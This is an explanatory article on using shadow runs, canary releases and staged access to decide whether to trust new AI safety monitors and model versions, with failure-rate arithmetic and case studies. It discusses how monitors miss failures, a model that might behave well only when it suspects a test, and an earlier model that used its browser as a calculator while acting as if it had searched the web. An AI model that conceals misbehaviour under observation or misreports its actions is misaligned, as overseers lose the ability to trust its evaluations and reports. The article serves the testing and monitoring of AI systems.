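# Shadow deployment as evidence for trusting new safety monitors and model versions

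## What shadow runs, canary releases and staged access are

Companies that offer AI models to the public often replace the model itself or a safety monitor. A safety monitor is a classifier or second model that reads inputs, outputs or actions and flags those it classifies as harmful or misaligned. Once the new model version or monitor (the candidate) has passed its tests, a team has to decide whether to rely on it instead of the one now in use (the current version). A wrong decision can lead to harmful answers, or to blocking customers who did nothing wrong, across the whole service.

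Passing the tests is limited evidence of how a candidate will behave in use, because test inputs are guesses at what users will send. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), on how software development changes when AI is part of the product, cites an interview study by Shankar and colleagues whose title gives the practitioners' view that "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". "Production" means the live service. Teams therefore try a candidate on real traffic in steps, each of which gives it more power to do good or harm.

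In a shadow run, or shadow deployment, the candidate receives copies of live inputs, and the team logs its outputs without letting them affect anything. A replay does the same with stored inputs. In a canary release, the candidate's outputs take effect on a small share of live traffic, and the team compares the results with those from a control group that the current version still serves. In staged access, the team opens a model to more people in steps and decides before each step whether to proceed. A careful team also writes down its pass criteria, the results that will let the candidate move on, before it reads the data.

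| Stage | Who sees the candidate's output | What can suffer harm | What the team can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The team | Very little, if the stored data stay private and the candidate's tools are simulated | How the candidate handles past inputs |
| Shadow run | The team | Shared systems, through extra load or side effects | How it handles today's inputs at live speed and volume |
| Canary release | A small share of users, who may not know it | Those users, and anyone their use affects | How people and surrounding systems react, compared with a control group |
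| Staged access | A chosen group, who usually know it | That group, and anyone its members could harm with the model | What people do with the model once they have it |

*PEAR* (2026), which describes an automated research system for industrial search, shows why a team might want both replay and shadow runs, although the two look alike in the table. In its replay stage, the candidate and the baseline rank results for the same historical requests, so the researchers can compare them request by request with few resources. Its shadow stage uses duplicated live requests and so reflects current conditions, but the two versions receive separate groups of requests and can't be compared request by request.

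Canary releases and staged access also overlap. *Canary Release* (2014), an early description of the technique, counts giving a new version to employees first as one way of choosing the canary group. A random slice of traffic makes the comparison with the control group fair because it resembles the rest of the traffic. Employees and invited testers aren't representative, but the company knows who they are and can ask them what happened.

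Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* gives an example of this order. Engineers first test a candidate against historical data, then run it in shadow on live inputs, then give it a small share of traffic. The system automatically returns to the old version if errors or delays pass a threshold. At the time of the paper, shadow testing covered more than 75% of the company's critical online uses.

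There is some direct evidence that shadow runs catch problems earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which uses robots and other embodied agents as its case study, tested upgraded components in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and then in shadow mode. It reports that shadow mode caught an average of 17 further cases of drift from policy and 8 cases of unstable retrying per run. The sandbox had caught none of the retry problems, which appeared only under live timing. But it had caught 18 stalls and 24 cases of policy drift by itself, so the shadow run could not replace it.

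### One request through a shadow run

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how far to dilute bleach for cleaning a bathroom. The company's routing software copies the request. It sends the original to the current version, whose answer the user reads, and the copy to the candidate, whose answer is logged. The copy usually takes a separate route so that a slow or crashed candidate does not keep the user waiting. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this as a ready-made feature. In AWS's *Shadow tests*, only the production answer returns to the application that sent the request, and the team chooses whether to discard the shadow answer or keep it for comparison.

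Speed and error counts are easy to compare. Content is harder, because two answers to the same question about bleach can differ in every sentence and both be fine. Twitter's engineers met a milder form of this problem in ordinary web services, where the data can change between calls. Their tool, described in X's *Diffy*, sends each request to the candidate and to two identical copies of the last known-good version. If the two copies disagree with each other, a disagreement with the candidate means little.

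If the candidate is a monitor, it receives a copy of the bleach question and the current model's answer, and its verdict is logged. The monitor might wrongly flag the exchange because it mentions a hazardous chemical. The user would still get the answer, and the team would find the false alarm in the log the next morning. Under enforcement, where a monitor's verdicts block, pause or alert, the same mistake would keep the answer from the user. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway to several vendors' models in which enforcement is turned on separately. New usage controls run in shadow until administrators understand their effect, partly because a rule that goes live directly also counts usage from before it started and can block people immediately.

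A shadow run leaves production unaffected only if the two versions share nothing that lets one affect the other. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* lists "zero impact to production environment" among the advantages, but Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that copied traffic can cause the versions to influence each other unexpectedly. For instance, a shared cache can make the candidate look faster than it is. A candidate that can send emails or edit files needs even stricter separation.

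### Why a monitor and a model differ

A monitor running in shadow reads real conversations and gives verdicts on them without affecting them, so users write what they would have written anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports such a run at Anthropic. The monitor looks for attempts to get a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It ran in shadow on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and flagged 0.05% of queries.

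A model's answers, by contrast, affect what the user says next. Say the current version gives the bleach user a ratio, and the user replies with a question about tiles. The candidate would have asked which surface needed cleaning, but the user never saw that question, so the rest of the recorded conversation follows from the current version's answer. The team can still give the candidate the conversation so far and collect one reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues do this at OpenAI by replaying the start of a past conversation and having the candidate write only the next response. They call the result a "single-turn approximation" and note that it may miss how users and the model adapt to each other. A live shadow run has the same gap, because its users are also replying to a model other than the candidate.

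How much the gap matters depends on what is being measured. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, tests whether a model keeps track of a user's situation over many turns. Feeding a model user messages from a conversation with a different model changed the scores a good deal, sometimes up and sometimes down. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which edits a model's past answers and replays the rest, lists the same weakness as a limitation, since the recorded users cannot react to the edits. In preliminary experiments, however, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. They were counting misbehaviour in single responses across a large body of traffic, where the exact history of any one conversation probably matters less than in a test of memory. One good reply is still weak evidence about how a candidate would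 behave forty turns into a conversation shaped by its own replies.

Web engineers made a similar distinction before chat models existed. According to *Dark Launching* (2020), hidden trials suit processes that run in the background of what users already do, while anything that depends on a user's choice needs a canary release. By this distinction, a monitor suits a hidden trial, but a chat model mostly needs a canary release.

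The monitor's advantage lasts only until enforcement begins. A blocked user rephrases, complains or leaves, so the conversation no longer matches the one in the shadow log. The first flag in a logged conversation is the most reliable evidence, because enforcement might have prevented everything after it.

### Counting a monitor's verdicts

A monitor's verdict can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, and engineers put the counts of all four in a confusion table. The numbers below are invented for a monitor that has read a million exchanges.

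| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 999,480 | 999,500 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that contains the harmful behaviour, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly, here 500 in a million, or 0.05%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 500, or 16%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%.

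A shadow log supplies the right-hand column without extra work. To measure precision, people have to read and judge the 500 flagged exchanges, which takes a few days. Measuring recall also requires knowing that the monitor missed 20 harmful exchanges, which are somewhere among the 999,500 it didn't flag. The flag rate is therefore weak evidence of what a monitor catches. A monitor that flagged 500 exchanges at random would have the same flag rate and would usually catch none of the 100 harmful ones.

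The 0.05% at Anthropic puts an upper limit on how many people the monitor would disturb. False alarms affect people once a monitor is live, and Anthropic tells customers in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* that its filters may occasionally block legitimate requests. To test resistance to attack, Cunningham and colleagues relied on a separate exercise, in which red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability.

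Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the monitor stays the same. Suppose only 10 of the million exchanges were harmful. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the monitor would catch 8 and wrongly flag about 420, so precision would fall from 16% to under 2%. A precision figure from one service, or from a test set in which half the items are harmful, therefore does not apply to a service with a different base rate.

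### Origins in web software

The practice comes from large websites, which first used it to test whether their servers could handle the load. Before Facebook opened its chat feature to 70 million users in 2008, it had ordinary Facebook pages connect to the chat servers, look up which friends were online and simulate sending messages, without showing anything on the page. Facebook (2008) called this a "dark launch". It began in February 2008, according to slides by Facebook's engineers reproduced in ProcessOne (2025).

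By the mid-2010s the method was common. *The Top 10 Adages in Continuous Deployment* (Parnin, Helms and colleagues, 2017) drew on a 2015 meeting of ten companies and included both dark launching and canary releasing in its glossary. It reports that Instagram often kept features dark for up to six months. Networking tools such as Istio later let engineers copy traffic (called "mirroring", or "teeing" at Google) with a few lines of configuration. Canary releases are named after the birds that coal miners carried to warn them of toxic gas. Engineers use these terms inconsistently, and some say "dark launch" when they mean a canary release, so when reading a report of such a trial, it is worth checking whether users saw the candidate's output.

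Along with the tools, safety work has inherited the assumption that if two versions give similar responses to a sufficiently large and diverse set of requests, engineers can treat them as equivalent. Microsoft quotes Diffy's developers making this argument. A new safety monitor is supposed to differ from the old one, so somebody has to judge each difference. Even a very large and diverse set of requests can also miss two kinds of behaviour.

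OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not turn up in a sample of a million. The chance of seeing it at all is a little under 10%. In a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day, the same failure would occur about ten times daily.

The other kind is strategic, meaning it depends on whether a model or human attacker expects to be observed, to be blocked or to succeed. People who attack a service during a shadow run face the current version. The candidate monitor blocks nothing, so they have no reason to look for its weak points until enforcement begins. With a candidate model, the worry is evaluation awareness, which means the model recognizes that it may be in a test, whether or not it says so. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a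 test could leave a clean log and then act differently in live use. A longer run is more likely to catch a rare failure, but it gives attackers no new reason to probe the monitor and gives the model no new reason to misbehave.

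## Setting up a shadow run and fixing the pass criteria

### Choosing which conversations to copy

A team setting up a shadow run first decides which requests to copy. Copying all of them is simple but expensive, because the candidate then needs about as much hardware as the current version. The team can instead copy a sample, but how it chooses the sample affects what it can learn from the log.

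Together AI, which hosts models for other businesses, offers several sampling rules. A uniform rule picks requests at random, say one in ten. A per-user rule copies every request from one user in ten. The per-user rule suits a monitor that should notice someone spreading a harmful project over many requests, since uniform sampling would capture only some of them, but a few very busy users can push the sampled share well away from 10%. Another rule lowers the sampling rate when traffic rises, which protects the candidate from overload but leaves busy hours under-represented in the log.

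Privacy further limits which conversations can be replayed. In most of their replays, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They excluded temporary chats, employee traffic, enterprise accounts, the coding tool Codex and the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not yet process. An automatic step removed account identifiers and identifying details before any evaluation, and the published results are aggregate rates. They acknowledge that these rates best represent the filtered traffic. The replays would have missed a candidate's misbehavior if it occurred mainly when users uploaded spreadsheets.

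Hospitals that test AI silently have similar rules. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service that hid the AI's findings from radiologists and anonymised all the data. Because patients' care did not change, hospital governance teams could approve the work as a service evaluation.

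A team can also measure a candidate's speed and error rate without keeping anything users wrote. In AWS's *Create a shadow test*, the team has to turn on logging of requests and responses if it wants them. But judging whether answers are safe requires the text, so the team should decide who may read it, and for how long, before the shadow run starts.

### Copying, isolating and logging

Sending copied requests to the candidate by a separate route keeps a crash from delaying users, but it also makes the candidate's failures easy to miss. At Together AI, copies sent while the candidate is starting up or unhealthy are dropped, and only the candidate's own shadow metrics record the loss. The documentation therefore advises checking that the expected number of copies arrived. With 200,000 requests an hour and a 10% sample, the log should gain about 20,000 entries an hour. If it gains only 14,000,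 the missing 6,000 may well be long or awkward requests on which the candidate failed, and averages over the rest would then overstate its performance.

The candidate also needs its own machines. AWS lets the team set the type and number of machines for each version separately, and Together AI refuses to send copies to a deployment that is already serving live traffic. Even on separate machines, the two versions may call the same database or search index. Google warns that in canary releases, bad behaviour in the new version can damage the control group as well, so comparing them may show no difference. It recommends also checking both versions against fixed standards, such as a maximum error rate.

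Next, the team has to stop the candidate from changing anything. If a user asks an assistant to pay a bill and the candidate also acts on its copy of the request, the user pays twice. Google gives a similar example in which artificial test traffic leads a billing system to contact card companies, which then charge real customers. Twitter (now X) says its Diffy tool ignores POST, PUT and DELETE requests by default "for safety reasons". These web requests normally create, change or remove data, so the parts of the candidate that write data go untested. A candidate that works through tools, such as a coding agent, can use simulated tools instead, as in OpenAI's replays.

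The log should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct each comparison. Each entry should include the exact version and settings of both systems, the time taken, the cost, any error and, where privacy rules allow, the input and both outputs. The log should also mark test entries so that engineers' own experiments aren't counted as live traffic.

### The Cloudflare outage of July 2019

A silent run can do serious harm if it shares machines with the live service. Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors, and its firewall checks web requests against a set of rules to block attacks. Engineers measure false alarms and missed attacks by running new rules in "simulate" mode, where the rules process real traffic without blocking any of it.

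On 2 July 2019 an engineer released a rule that was meant to run in this mode. Graham-Cumming (2019) explains in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that the rule contained a search pattern that could force the firewall to try an enormous number of ways of matching a piece of text. The firewall had to run the search even though it would ignore the result. Use of the processors handling web traffic rose to nearly 100% worldwide, and visitors to Cloudflare customers' sites saw error pages. The outage lasted 27 minutes, and at one point Cloudflare had lost 80% of its traffic.

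The rule had passed its tests, which checked whether rules caught attacks and let ordinary requests through, but not whether they used too much processor time. Cloudflare released most software in steps, first to its own employees and then to small groups of customers. Firewall rules skipped these steps so the company could respond quickly to new attacks, and the procedure let this rule skip them too, although it was not urgent. Once the trouble began, engineers struggled to reach the off switch because they logged in through a Cloudflare product that was also down.

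Graham-Cumming lists eleven contributing problems, but not that simulated rules ran on the same machines as enforced ones, although the post explains that simulated rules had to execute. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), an outside analysis, includes the shared machines. This seems right, because on separate machines the same bad pattern would have ruined the trial without taking down the websites.

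Cloudflare restored a limit on processor use that engineers had removed by mistake some weeks earlier, and planned to release non-emergency rules in steps. AI monitors need similar precautions if they run in the path of the original request, with their verdicts ignored, instead of receiving a copy elsewhere. A monitor that hangs there can hold up every answer, so it needs a strict time limit, a small share of traffic at first, and an off switch that still works when the service is down.

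### Measuring chance differences first

Chat models usually generate text partly at random, so the current version will sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. The team can measure how often this happens by running two copies of the current version on the same prompts, as Diffy does, before comparing it with the candidate.

A single request is not enough to separate chance from a real change. X gives the example of a response that contains a random yes or no. On half of all requests the two copies of the old version agree, and on half of those the new version differs from them. So 25% of requests look like a fault in the new version when nothing is wrong. Diffy avoids this error by comparing, over many requests, how often the new version disagrees with an old copy and how often the two old copies disagree with each other.

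Suppose a team sends 10,000 requests to two copies of its current chat model, A and B, and to a candidate model, and records only whether each one refused to answer. The counts below are invented.

| Comparison | Only A refused | Only the other refused | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (same version) | 203 | 197 | 400 (4%) |
| A and the candidate | 210 | 490 | 700 (7%) |

The current version's two sets of decisions, A and B, differ on 4% of requests, so only about 3 of the candidate's 7 percentage points of disagreement need another explanation. With 10,000 requests, chance would typically move that gap by about a third of a point, so the gap is very unlikely to be luck. A and B also refused nearly the same number of requests, while the candidate refused 280 more than A. Still, about 200 of the candidate's 490 new refusals should be the kind of difference that also appears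 between A and B. Running those 490 requests several more times on both versions would help identify the ones the candidate consistently refuses.

The 4% figure doesn't measure how serious a difference is. A candidate could disagree with A on exactly 4% of requests and still give dangerous instructions in ten of them. The team should compare serious categories separately, even if the overall gap is small.

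Running the current version in shadow also tests the set-up. If that version behaves differently in shadow than it does live, the set-up is at fault. Williams and colleagues checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4 and comparing the rates of misbehaviour with those in live use. Most of their largest forecasting errors came from mismatches between replay and live conditions. Their worst forecast, for one kind of misbehaviour, was 21 times too low. They estimate that if the replay had matched live conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

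The hosting service can limit how a team runs these checks. AWS allows only one shadow version at a time, so a team there would shadow a copy of the current version first, then the candidate. Together AI can send each copied request to several versions at once, so changes in traffic from week to week don't affect the comparison.

### What shadow runs find best

Shadow runs work best for finding faults that can be recognised without judging the content of an answer. AWS recommends them for catching configuration errors and for comparing error rates and response times. A candidate that crashes on very long inputs will also crash on them in shadow. Cost is just as easy to see. If the candidate's answers are a third longer at the same price per word, they cost a third more to produce.

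Response times need more care because, as Google notes, performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. If the candidate receives a tenth of the traffic on a full-sized set of machines, each machine carries only a tenth of the usual load. Giving the candidate a tenth of the machines makes the test fairer, as does including the busiest hours.

Shadow runs are also good at exposing differences between the data a team used in development and the data the model receives in use. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running prediction models inside medical records, recommends these silent trials partly to check that the data connections work. Shadow runs can also expose a flaw in how researchers chose their patients. For instance, a team might have left out patients whose diagnosis stayed unclear, but nobody can know who those patients will be on the day the model makes its prediction.

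The best-documented case comes from Toronto. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients, which the doctors treating them could not see.

The researchers measured accuracy partly by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing. The figures are for the version that used only images.

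| Test | AUROC | Unobstructed kidneys correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | 0.90 | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 0% |
| First silent trial, after the repair | 0.84 | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model classified every kidney as obstructed, mainly because the development images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the accuracy. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different balance of left and right kidneys, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

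Kwong and colleagues found this repair by trying changes on the first trial's data, so the 0.84 is weaker evidence than a result on new patients would be. They therefore ran the second trial on new patients. By then they had also retrained the model on the first trial's data, so the rise to 0.92 isn't due to the file format alone. The repaired model still misclassified about half of the unobstructed kidneys as obstructed. Whether that was good enough depended on the hospital's requirements, which a team should set before it sees the results.

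### Fixing the pass criteria before reading the log

The people who judge a shadow run have often spent months building the candidate and want it to pass. Wei Wu, an independent researcher who runs an AI agent system, describes the opposite pressure in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026). Useful checks had previously stayed in shadow mode indefinitely because people feared noisy alerts. Fixing the pass criteria early limits both kinds of bias.

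Fixing the criteria before the run also keeps a team from picking results that arose by chance. Suppose a team compares 20 unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck when the candidate is no worse than the current version. The chance that at least one looks bad is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team that chooses which measures count after seeing the results can find a reason to reject almost any candidate, or can justify accepting one by ignoring the bad results. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen measures, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. Even with twelve, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%, so the team should state in the criteria what happens when a single measure narrowly fails.

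The team needs to set the limits carefully, because limits that are too loose let bad candidates through, and limits that are too strict reject good ones and eventually make the team stop trusting the process. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how the Duke Institute for Health Innovation has clinicians help choose the outcome measures before anyone builds a model, and sets performance targets relative to current practice. When the institute evaluates models on past patients, before any silent run, its measures include the number of alerts per shift and the cost of each false alarm. Those measures are useful for a safety monitor too, since a team of three reviewers can only read so many flags in a day.

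For the monitor on the chat assistant, the criteria might require that it flag no more than 0.06% of exchanges, that reviewers judge at least 15% of a random sample of 300 flagged exchanges to be harmful, that 99% of verdicts arrive within 300 milliseconds, and that the log contain at least 99.5% of the expected copies. These numbers are only illustrations. The same page should name the person who decides and say whether a repair during the run means starting the run again. Usually it should, because the earlier days tested a different monitor. The length of the run is calculated separately.

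A team sometimes has to make changes after fixing the criteria, and it should disclose them. Williams and colleagues froze their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the live measurements, but they disclosed that the predictions included a change they had made to their software after the model's release. Their predictions therefore leave a little more room for bias than ones made entirely before release, and the disclosure lets readers take this into account.

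### A monitor that passed and then stayed silent

Wu applied fixed criteria to a monitor in a running system that writes regular digests and analyses. The monitor looks for cases where the system turns an internal error into fluent but false text. In one earlier incident, the system wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" based on captured error pages. Five fixed rules scan each text for known signs of trouble. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text and must quote its evidence word for word.

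Before reading the shadow data, Wu set three conditions for turning on enforcement, which meant letting the monitor's verdicts lower quality scores and alert a person. Every systematic false alarm had to be fixed, the monitor had to make at least one confirmed catch or complete a clean run, and running it on a day without flags had to cost almost nothing.

On the first day of the shadow stage, a rule against repeated filler text fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. Under enforcement, this false alarm would have recurred daily. Wu fixed the rule the same day, before the official run began, and the monitor then went 26 days without flagging anything. It met all three conditions, and enforcement began.

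Over the next 12 recorded days of enforcement the monitor again flagged nothing, so its precision was zero correct flags divided by zero flags. Wu had committed in advance to treating a quiet period as an absence of evidence, and so reported precision as undefined rather than reporting that the monitor had made no mistakes.

The second condition was weak, however, because a clean run was enough to satisfy it. A monitor that could detect nothing would have met all three conditions. Wu argues that a monitor that raises no false alarms does little harm when switched on and can be switched off again with one setting. That is a reasonable argument for adding a monitor, but it would be a poor reason to remove an existing one.

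Tests on stored examples gave better evidence of what the monitor could catch. Its rules caught all 6 known failures and wrongly flagged none of 4 sound texts, but they caught none of 4 unfamiliar failures, such as an invented conference acceptance. The language model might have caught some of them, but it reads a text only after a rule has fired, so it would not have seen those four.

Later events suggest that the monitor sometimes raised no flag because it had missed a failure. By 5 October 2026, it had been enforcing for another 56 recorded days without a flag. During that time, someone reading a nightly report noticed that the system had invented a credibility label and rated a social-media source too highly. None of the original five rules could have caught either error, and Wu added a sixth that does. A code audit in late September also found that when a source ran several times a day,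 the monitor had been reading only the last section, so the days without flags covered less text than a reader of the log would assume.

The evidence comes from one small system, and the person who built it also judged the results. Anthropic's Claude helped build the monitor and drafted the paper. There were only 14 stored examples, so the detection figures are weak evidence about other monitors. The engineering faults are easier to generalise because they don't depend on how good the monitor's judgement is.

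Two of those faults stopped the monitor's verdicts from taking effect. In the first, the setting meant to turn on enforcement never reached the monitor's program. Wu found this by checking the connection before relying on it. In the second, on the first day of enforcement, the software added the verdicts to a list only after it had prepared the material for scoring. The scores were therefore exactly what they would have been in shadow, although reports were labelled as if the verdicts had affected them. An audit caught the fault within a day. The live results could not have revealed it, because when a monitor issues no verdicts, the scores are the same whether or not it is connected. A shadow run never uses this part of the system, so the team has to test it separately by sending a known harmful example through the enforcing path and checking that the block or alert happens.

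## How long to run it, and what a run without failures proves

How long a shadow run should last depends less on calendar time than on how many conversations the candidate handles. The rarer the failure the team wants to rule out, the more conversations the run needs.

### The limit after a clean run

Suppose a candidate model gives a dangerous answer in a fraction p of conversations, and that each conversation is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one conversation without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p for which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

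p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Even after 100 conversations without a failure, the exact limit is 2.95% and 3/n gives 3%.

After a clean run of 1 million conversations, the limit is therefore 3 failures per million. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would give 300 dangerous answers a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but a clean run isn't enough to determine which. If the true rate were 1 in a million, about 37% of such runs would still be clean.

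The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, at least 95% of runs this long would have contained a failure. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the run. A run with one failure still gives a limit, of about 4.7/n, and a run with two gives about 6.3/n.

Rearranging the formula gives the length of the run. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day, the team needs about 300 million without a failure to rule out more than one failure a day. Collecting them takes 30 days if the team copies 10% of the traffic, and 300 days if it copies 1%.

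By the same arithmetic, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million (1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000). The team would need about 7 million conversations for an even chance of seeing it, and about 30 million for a 95% chance.

### When reviewers miss some failures

All of this assumes that reviewers notice every failure in the log. In practice, the people or automated graders who read the answers miss some of the dangerous ones. If their recall is s, they find failures at a rate of p × s, and the upper limit on p rises to about 3/(n × s).

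| Conversations with no failure found | Limit if reviewers catch every failure | Failures a day at that limit | Failures a day if they catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 per million | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 300 | 600 |
| 100 million | 0.03 per million | 3 | 6 |

*Failures a day are for a service with 100 million conversations a day.*

The team can estimate s by planting known failures in the log and counting how many the reviewers find, but a small test leaves s uncertain too. If they find all 20 planted failures, the 95% lower limit on s is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%. Planted failures also tend to be of familiar kinds. A clean log judged by Wei Wu's rules, which missed all the unfamiliar examples, would limit only the rate of familiar failures. For a kind of failure that reviewers never recognise, s is zero, so even a long clean run puts no limit on the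 rate. If the candidate is a monitor, the team needs a separate audit of unflagged traffic to find its misses.

### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of failure

Ruling out a kind of failure that nobody has described yet takes more data, because an auditor may not recognise a pattern from one strange answer. Williams and colleagues calculated how much more when they preregistered (filed in advance) their hypotheses and tests for GPT-5.4. One hypothesis was that no new type of misaligned behaviour occurred in ChatGPT traffic above a certain rate. They tested it on live traffic after the release, but the same calculation would apply to a shadow log.

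They assumed that their audit would find any new type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. They allowed for up to 10 new types, and wanted at most a 5% chance that any type above the threshold would appear fewer than 10 times. Dividing the 5% among 10 types leaves 0.5% for each, so the threshold is the rate at which a type has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times.

For a rare event in a large sample, that happens when the expected number of appearances is about 20. The sample had about 700,000 responses, so the limit of what the test could rule out was roughly 0.003%, or one in every 35,000 responses. At that rate, a new type of misbehaviour would occur nearly 2,900 times a day in a system producing 100 million responses a day. The 3/n rule would have given a limit almost seven times lower for the same sample.

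Most of the difference comes from requiring 10 appearances. If one appearance were enough, the threshold would fall to about 0.76 in 100,000. Allowing for 100 new types instead of 10 would raise the threshold by only about a fifth, so a team that isn't sure how many types to expect can use a high estimate.

The weakest part is the assumption that the audit catches every behaviour that appears 10 times. The evidence for it is a single case, in which the audit would have found "calculator hacking" in an earlier model's simulated traffic. The model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, because the behaviour was relatively common. The audit may well miss a subtler behaviour, such as advice slanted in a consistent direction, even if it appears hundreds of times.

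### Clusters, drift and changed candidates

Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose the candidate fails in every conversation with 1 user in 30,000, perhaps because those users write in a language it handles badly. That is 33 failures per million conversations. A sample of 1 million conversations from 50,000 users, 20 from each, has a 19% chance of including none of those users. The run would then show no failures even though the true rate was eleven times the limit. The relevant n for failures of this kind is closer to the number of users than to the number of conversations. This is a drawback of copying every request from a small set of users.

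Traffic also changes over time. At 100 million conversations a day, a team that copies all traffic collects a million conversations within 15 minutes, but the sample covers only what people ask during that time. Copying about 0.14% of traffic for a week gives the same sample size and covers nights and weekends. Even a week may be too short. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions the company gives the model) may explain part of this. A failure that occurs only after a particular trigger, such as a date, may have no chance of appearing during the run.

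Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. The only way they see to become confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. This is another reason to restart the count after a repair. For a language model, a new system prompt or further training should restart the count just as a code change does.

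The team should also record every attempt, because a run without failures can look like good evidence when the failed runs before it aren't reported. If a candidate's true failure rate is 3 in a million, each run of a million has a 5% chance of having no failures. A team that makes a repair that doesn't help after each failed run and then tries again has about an even chance of getting a run without failures within 14 attempts.

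### The argument from flight software

Engineers who build software for aircraft met these limits decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a failure-free test could say about such a target. They considered an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate and then watches the program run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it survives another t hours is

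t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a program that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running cleanly for another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion clean hours, the observer would first have to watch a billion, which is about 114,000 years. After a million clean conversations, the chat assistant has an even chance of getting through the next million without a failure, but at 100 million conversations a day, that takes less than 15 minutes. Its chance of getting through the first day is about 1%.

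Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

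Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

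Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A program that handles one input a day but can be tested on ten a second would need only 1.3 years of testing. AI companies have a related advantage because they can run many copies of a model at once. A large service could collect 300 million conversations in a few days. Judging them is harder. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four model releases. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and noted the same change in ordinary software. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt was now about whether to trust the test equipment and the method for deciding if an output was correct.

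### What earlier evidence can add

One reply to this argument is that nobody starts in complete ignorance. The team may know that the candidate is a small change to a model with a good record, or that the same methods have worked before. Littlewood and Strigini's mathematics can include such knowledge. In the simplest form, earlier evidence counts as b extra clean trials, and the limit after n actual clean trials becomes about 3/(n + b).

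This shows how much of a conclusion rests on the earlier evidence. If the shadow run produces a million clean conversations and the earlier evidence is worth another million, the limit falls from 3 to 1.5 per million. Lowering it to 1 in 100 million would require earlier evidence worth 299 million clean conversations, and the shadow run would then contribute a third of one percent of the total.

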